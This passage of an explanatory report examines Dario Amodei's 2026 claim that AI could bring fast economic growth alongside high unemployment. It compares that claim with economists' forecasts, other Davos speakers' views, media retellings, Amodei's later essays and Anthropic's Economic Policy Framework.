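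Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, said growth could stay strong while unemployment rose, and warned that the Fed might not be able to help without adding to inflation. The Fed usually fights unemployment by cutting interest rates so that people and companies spend more. That works when customers are buying too little, but it does much less for an accountant who would have to become an electrician to find work. Cook's account fits the Anthropic model, in which people are out of work because they are slow to change occupations. Rate cuts would be more likely to help if lost wages were holding back spending.

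Economists who have estimated the effects of very powerful AI mostly expect something milder than the combination of fast growth and high unemployment that Amodei described. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public. It asked everyone to suppose that by 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, a scenario the economists gave a 14 percent chance.

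In that case, the median economist expected growth of 3.3 percent a year in the late 2020s and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. The same economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth above 5.5 percent in the earlier period, so Amodei's 5 percent is near the top of the forecast range and his 10 percent is far above it. The AI specialists expected 5.3 percent by the late 2040s. A blog post about the survey (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) gives the unemployment forecast as 6 percent in both 2030 and 2050.

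GDP in Anthropic's extreme scenario grows by about 7 percent a year on average between 2024 and 2030, twice what these economists expected from AI that was at least as capable. Differences in adoption probably explain much of the gap. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay the use of such systems, while the extreme scenario assumes that people use AI for 60 percent of what it can do. To explain why they expected nearly ordinary growth overall, economists mentioned slow adoption, an aging population, possible shortages of infrastructure and how long earlier technologies took to affect the economy. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. So someone could accept everything Amodei says about AI's abilities and still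 reject his growth figures.

The economists expected AI to affect employment mostly by causing people to leave the labor force. In the rapid-progress case, they forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that drop to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. Retraining would recover only about one percentage point of the drop, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey.

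In Anthropic's model, by contrast, displaced workers keep looking until they find a job, so they all count as unemployed. In the economists' forecast, AI drives some people out of the labor force. If those people also kept looking for work, the unemployment rate in 2050 would be about 12 percent instead of 6. That is slightly more unemployment than Amodei described at Davos, but the economy in the forecast grows by only 3.5 percent a year.

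## How have others answered and used the claim?

Other speakers at Davos often discussed AI and jobs, but they mostly did not address Amodei's point that high unemployment could come with fast growth. Amodei kept raising the idea in 2026, and in June Anthropic based a set of proposals to the US government on it. Many of his critics have questioned his motives rather than his numbers.

### Other speakers at Davos

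Demis Hassabis discussed jobs with Amodei on their shared panel, before the Journal interview, so he was responding to the forecast about entry-level jobs and not to the pairing of fast GDP growth with high unemployment. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the moderator, told him that, according to the studies she had read, US unemployment had risen recently because companies hired too many people after the pandemic. She asked whether new jobs would replace the lost ones, as economists have usually argued.

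Demis Hassabis thought that for about the next five years, new jobs would appear as AI disrupted old ones. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he expected AI to start affecting junior jobs and internships in 2026, and saw some evidence of slower hiring. But he thought students who became very good with AI tools could more than make up for that. He put AGI five to ten years away and said that once it arrives, "we would be in uncharted territory", so his answer doesn't rule out high unemployment in the 2030s. Amodei replied that they might be saying the same thing with different timelines.

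Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), was closer to Amodei on entry-level work. IANS's *A tsunami is hitting labour market with AI* reported that she had compared AI to a tsunami by 21 January, and Fortune (2026) reported the same comparison from a panel two days later. She said AI tends to eliminate the tasks that make up entry-level jobs, so young people struggle to find a good position. Some other workers, she said, earn more because AI makes them more productive. She probably reached this view independently of Amodei, since the IMF had estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect about 40 percent of jobs worldwide.

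Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was much more optimistic. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Plumbers in Demand as AI Upends Job Market* (2026) reports that he expected plumbers, electricians and construction workers to command "six-figure salaries" because of the demand for data centers. In the company's own account, *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, he distinguished the tasks in a job from its purpose. He joked that someone watching him work might take him for a typist, but said automating the typing wouldn't eliminate his job. He also said hospitals that use AI become more productive and then hire more nurses.

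Huang's argument works where customers want much more of a service and people still have to provide part of it. It doesn't apply to jobs that AI can do entirely, and few office workers could quickly become electricians. Nvidia sells the chips for those data centers, so Huang has a commercial reason for optimism.

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, shared Amodei's worry about speed. Computer Weekly reported him saying that AI would eliminate some jobs, change others and "probably" add some, but that it "may go too fast for society". He warned of civil unrest. According to *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (Fore, 2026), he would welcome a government ban on mass layoffs due to AI, a stronger measure than anything Amodei proposed to Tucker.

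Executives also disagreed widely in private. *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout* (Shontell, 2026) describes more than a dozen meetings in which opinions ranged from every job being replaced to a decade of job growth. One technology executive from Asia expected steep job losses for a few years and then a steep recovery, which would allow for high unemployment, but only temporarily.

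David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, told Shontell that the worry was overblown given current job numbers. But Amodei had said on the panel that AI was only beginning to affect employment, so the January 2026 job numbers could not disprove his forecast for the next five years. Bill McDermott, who runs the software company ServiceNow, said he had moved employees into other roles when AI took over their work. That is easier for a growing company than for an economy in which many employers at once need fewer people.

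### How the remark changed in retelling

Some reports gave the wrong unemployment figure for Amodei's Davos remark. Two days after the interview, AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026) attributed to him the figures of 10 to 20 percent unemployment and 5 to 10 percent growth. He told Tucker unemployment of 10 percent. The 10 to 20 percent range comes from the Axios article of May 2025.

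Other reports presented possibilities as predictions. LatestLY's *Anthropic CEO Calls for Government Action Against AI Job Displacement* states that Amodei "predicts significant white-collar unemployment". At Journal House he predicted fast growth and the displacement of many workers, but said only that high unemployment could follow. Shontell wrote that Amodei thought software engineers were six to 12 months from being obsolete. On the panel, he had said that AI "might" be that close to doing "most, maybe all" of what engineers do, and that employers would take longer to act on it.

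LatestLY, an Indian news site, also presented the January interview as new. Its article of 1 June 2026 described Amodei as "speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos", although the meeting had ended more than four months earlier. It also made his remarks look current by setting them beside Anthropic's then-current valuation, reportedly close to $900 billion. Anyone following his views through such reports would wrongly think he had repeated the Davos warning after his more hopeful remarks in May.

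In September, the Anthropic Institute's economic model provided new figures for fast growth combined with high unemployment. The headline of Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) uses the word "could", but its figures come from the most extreme of the model's three scenarios.

### What Amodei said after Davos

Within a week of the interview, Amodei gave a higher growth figure, but no unemployment rate, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year "may be possible" (at 20 percent, an economy doubles in less than four years) and credited the estimate to his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. But that essay offered 20 percent as a dream scenario for developing countries, which can grow faster by adopting technology that already exists elsewhere, while the new one applied a similar figure to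 growth in general.

The essay contains his fullest argument for why people would not simply find other jobs, as farmers did when machines took over their work. He gave four reasons:

- AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did, and people need time to adapt.
- It affects many similar occupations at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require much the same abilities, so someone who lost one could normally move to another. AI could disrupt all three, and also do the new jobs that would otherwise replace them.
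- It tends to master easier work before harder work. The people it displaces first may therefore be those with lower cognitive ability, which retraining can't easily change.
- Developers look for what their models do badly and train the next model to do it. People may not keep the leftover tasks for long.

Amodei acknowledged that speed alone would make the transition painful but would not prevent a recovery. The other reasons could make unemployment last. He had not told Tucker whether he meant a temporary spike in unemployment or a permanent condition, but the essay shows he worried about both.

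Amodei also answered an objection based on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trading even with someone who is better at everything, if each side specializes in what it does relatively well. He replied that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, the cost of arranging the exchange could exceed the value of their work. Even if it didn't, wages might be very low. If people accepted those wages, though, the result would be low pay rather than high unemployment.

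Amodei sounded more hopeful on 5 May, when he sat beside Dimon at an Anthropic event in New York. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. He invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased total coal use. Cheaper work can likewise raise the demand for it. But to save every job, demand has to grow as much as productivity. If each worker produces ten times as much and customers buy only five times as much, employers need half as many workers.

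Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, saw this as a change of narrative. He suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind or found optimism more useful while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. But Amodei had already used the 90 percent example in January to describe a stage that farming passed through before machines did nearly all the work, and had said he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same path to full employment. In May he again warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

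A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warned of an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". In a footnote, he repeated that the pace of AI might overwhelm both the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. He did not give a growth or unemployment rate.

His position hardly changed between January and June, but he became less confident that the damage would last. In June he wrote only of a "decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss, and said more about new work and about slowing layoffs. "Hyper-inequality" is a broader claim than 10 percent unemployment, because inequality can rise while nearly everyone has a job.

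The larger disagreement may be inside Anthropic, Amodei's own company. In July, Fortune reported that Peter McCrory, an economist there, saw no sign yet of the disruption Amodei forecast. He accepted that something like it could happen if AI began to automate innovation itself, but not as soon or on the scale Amodei described.

### Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework alongside the June essay. The framework proposes different measures for three levels of unemployment, and the second level matches the figure Amodei gave at Davos.

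| Unemployment rate | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans; wage insurance; easier occupational licensing; tax credits for companies that retrain and keep staff; training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; help for workers in hard-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; possible new taxes on capital, consumption or AI use; possible basic income or public funds that own shares in AI companies; more public spending on jobs such as care and teaching |

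Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a lower-paid job. Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for it is encouraging in the United States but weaker in Canada and Germany. The investment accounts would take years to grow, so Anthropic wants to start them early, but they would do little for anyone who lost a job soon.

Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because it is a familiar number that governments already measure regularly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, adds that if growth and unemployment rise together, high unemployment is "the single strongest signal" that much of society is missing out on the gains. Most people receive their share of economic growth through wages. In an ordinary recession, high unemployment comes with lower output, so there is less to share. When output is booming,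 the income exists but goes to other people, and the government can redistribute it.

However, the unemployment rate would miss some outcomes that economists consider likely. If people left the labor force, as the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected, or accepted much lower pay, the rate could stay near normal and trigger only the mildest set of measures. Anthropic recognizes this problem and wants governments to also watch wages, underemployment, labor force participation and labor's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

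The unemployment rate also can't show what caused the unemployment. A financial crisis could push it to 10 percent even if AI played no part. Longer unemployment benefits would make sense in either case, but paying companies to keep staff could be a mistake if AI had permanently reduced the need for workers. Anthropic says it would phase out some of the earlier measures if the change proved lasting.

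In the framework, Anthropic is also less optimistic about public finances than Amodei was at Davos, where he said the budget might balance without anyone trying. The United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. Anthropic warns that if more income goes to capital, the government will collect a shrinking share of a growing economy just as it needs to support more people.

Both could be partly right. Suppose the government takes 30 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income. In the Institute's extreme scenario, labor share falls from 60 to about 45 percent and GDP is about 32 percent higher than without AI. Tax revenue would fall from 24 to about 22 percent of GDP, but would still be about 20 percent higher in dollars than without AI. The extra revenue would cover only about half of the transfer needed, by Korinek and colleagues' calculation, to keep office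 workers' incomes at their no-AI level. Growth would help pay for redistribution, as Amodei said, but in this example the government would also have to raise taxes or borrow.

If unemployment reached 10 percent, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives that slow how quickly companies replace workers. It wants them to apply to every company, because one that slowed alone would lose business to its rivals. Amodei took a similar position in December, when he said that risks to employment could limit the speed of AI deployment but opposed a unilateral pause by the US industry, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*.

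### The dispute over his motives

The charge that Amodei's warnings are marketing predates the Davos interview. CNN (2025) described his May 2025 forecast as "calibrated to sound just outrageous enough" to attract attention to Anthropic, days after the company released a major update to Claude. Investors will pay more for a company whose product can replace office workers than for one whose product saves them a little time. LatestLY connected his forecasts to Anthropic's valuation in the same way.

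Some readers commenting on Slashdot's excerpt of the Davos story were just as suspicious. One wrote that hype and gloom are both ways to bring in money, and another thought Anthropic wanted a government subsidy. A third defended Amodei for speaking out. These comments show that some people were suspicious at the time, but they are not evidence of what Amodei intended.

In October 2025, Sacks made a related charge about regulation, accusing Anthropic on X of using fear to obtain rules that would favor it. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark about the dangers of AI, not to the job forecasts. Strict rules can protect established companies because large companies can more easily afford testing and lawyers. In June, Amodei proposed mandatory testing only for models above a certain level of computing power. That would spare small developers, though it could still burden a new company trying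 to catch up with Anthropic.

Amodei answered in the June essay that he warns about job losses so that governments and companies have the best chance to adapt, not because he wants to be a "prophet of doom". He also rejected the idea, popular in the industry, that AI needs "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because they see that the risks are real.

Some of what Anthropic supports would cost it money, including taxes on AI companies and limits on how fast its customers replace staff. It also committed $350 million, about 3.5 percent of its 2025 revenue, to policy research and an early-career fellowship program. Other proposals could benefit it. For example, letting the public investment accounts hold stakes in AI companies would create new demand for those stakes. Speaking out has not obviously hurt Anthropic's business. Amodei noted in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the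 company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a year when it publicly opposed some government policies.

Critics have found a selfish motive for both Amodei's warnings and his optimism in May, so suspicion of his motives doesn't help much in judging whether he is right. An investment commentator attacked the numbers themselves in Advisorpedia's *False Prophets Are Rising*, calling the 2025 version, 10 percent growth with 20 percent unemployment, "preposterous". But the US economy matched those figures in 1934, by the older count of unemployment. The commentator would have a stronger case for doubting that this could happen outside the recovery from a depression.
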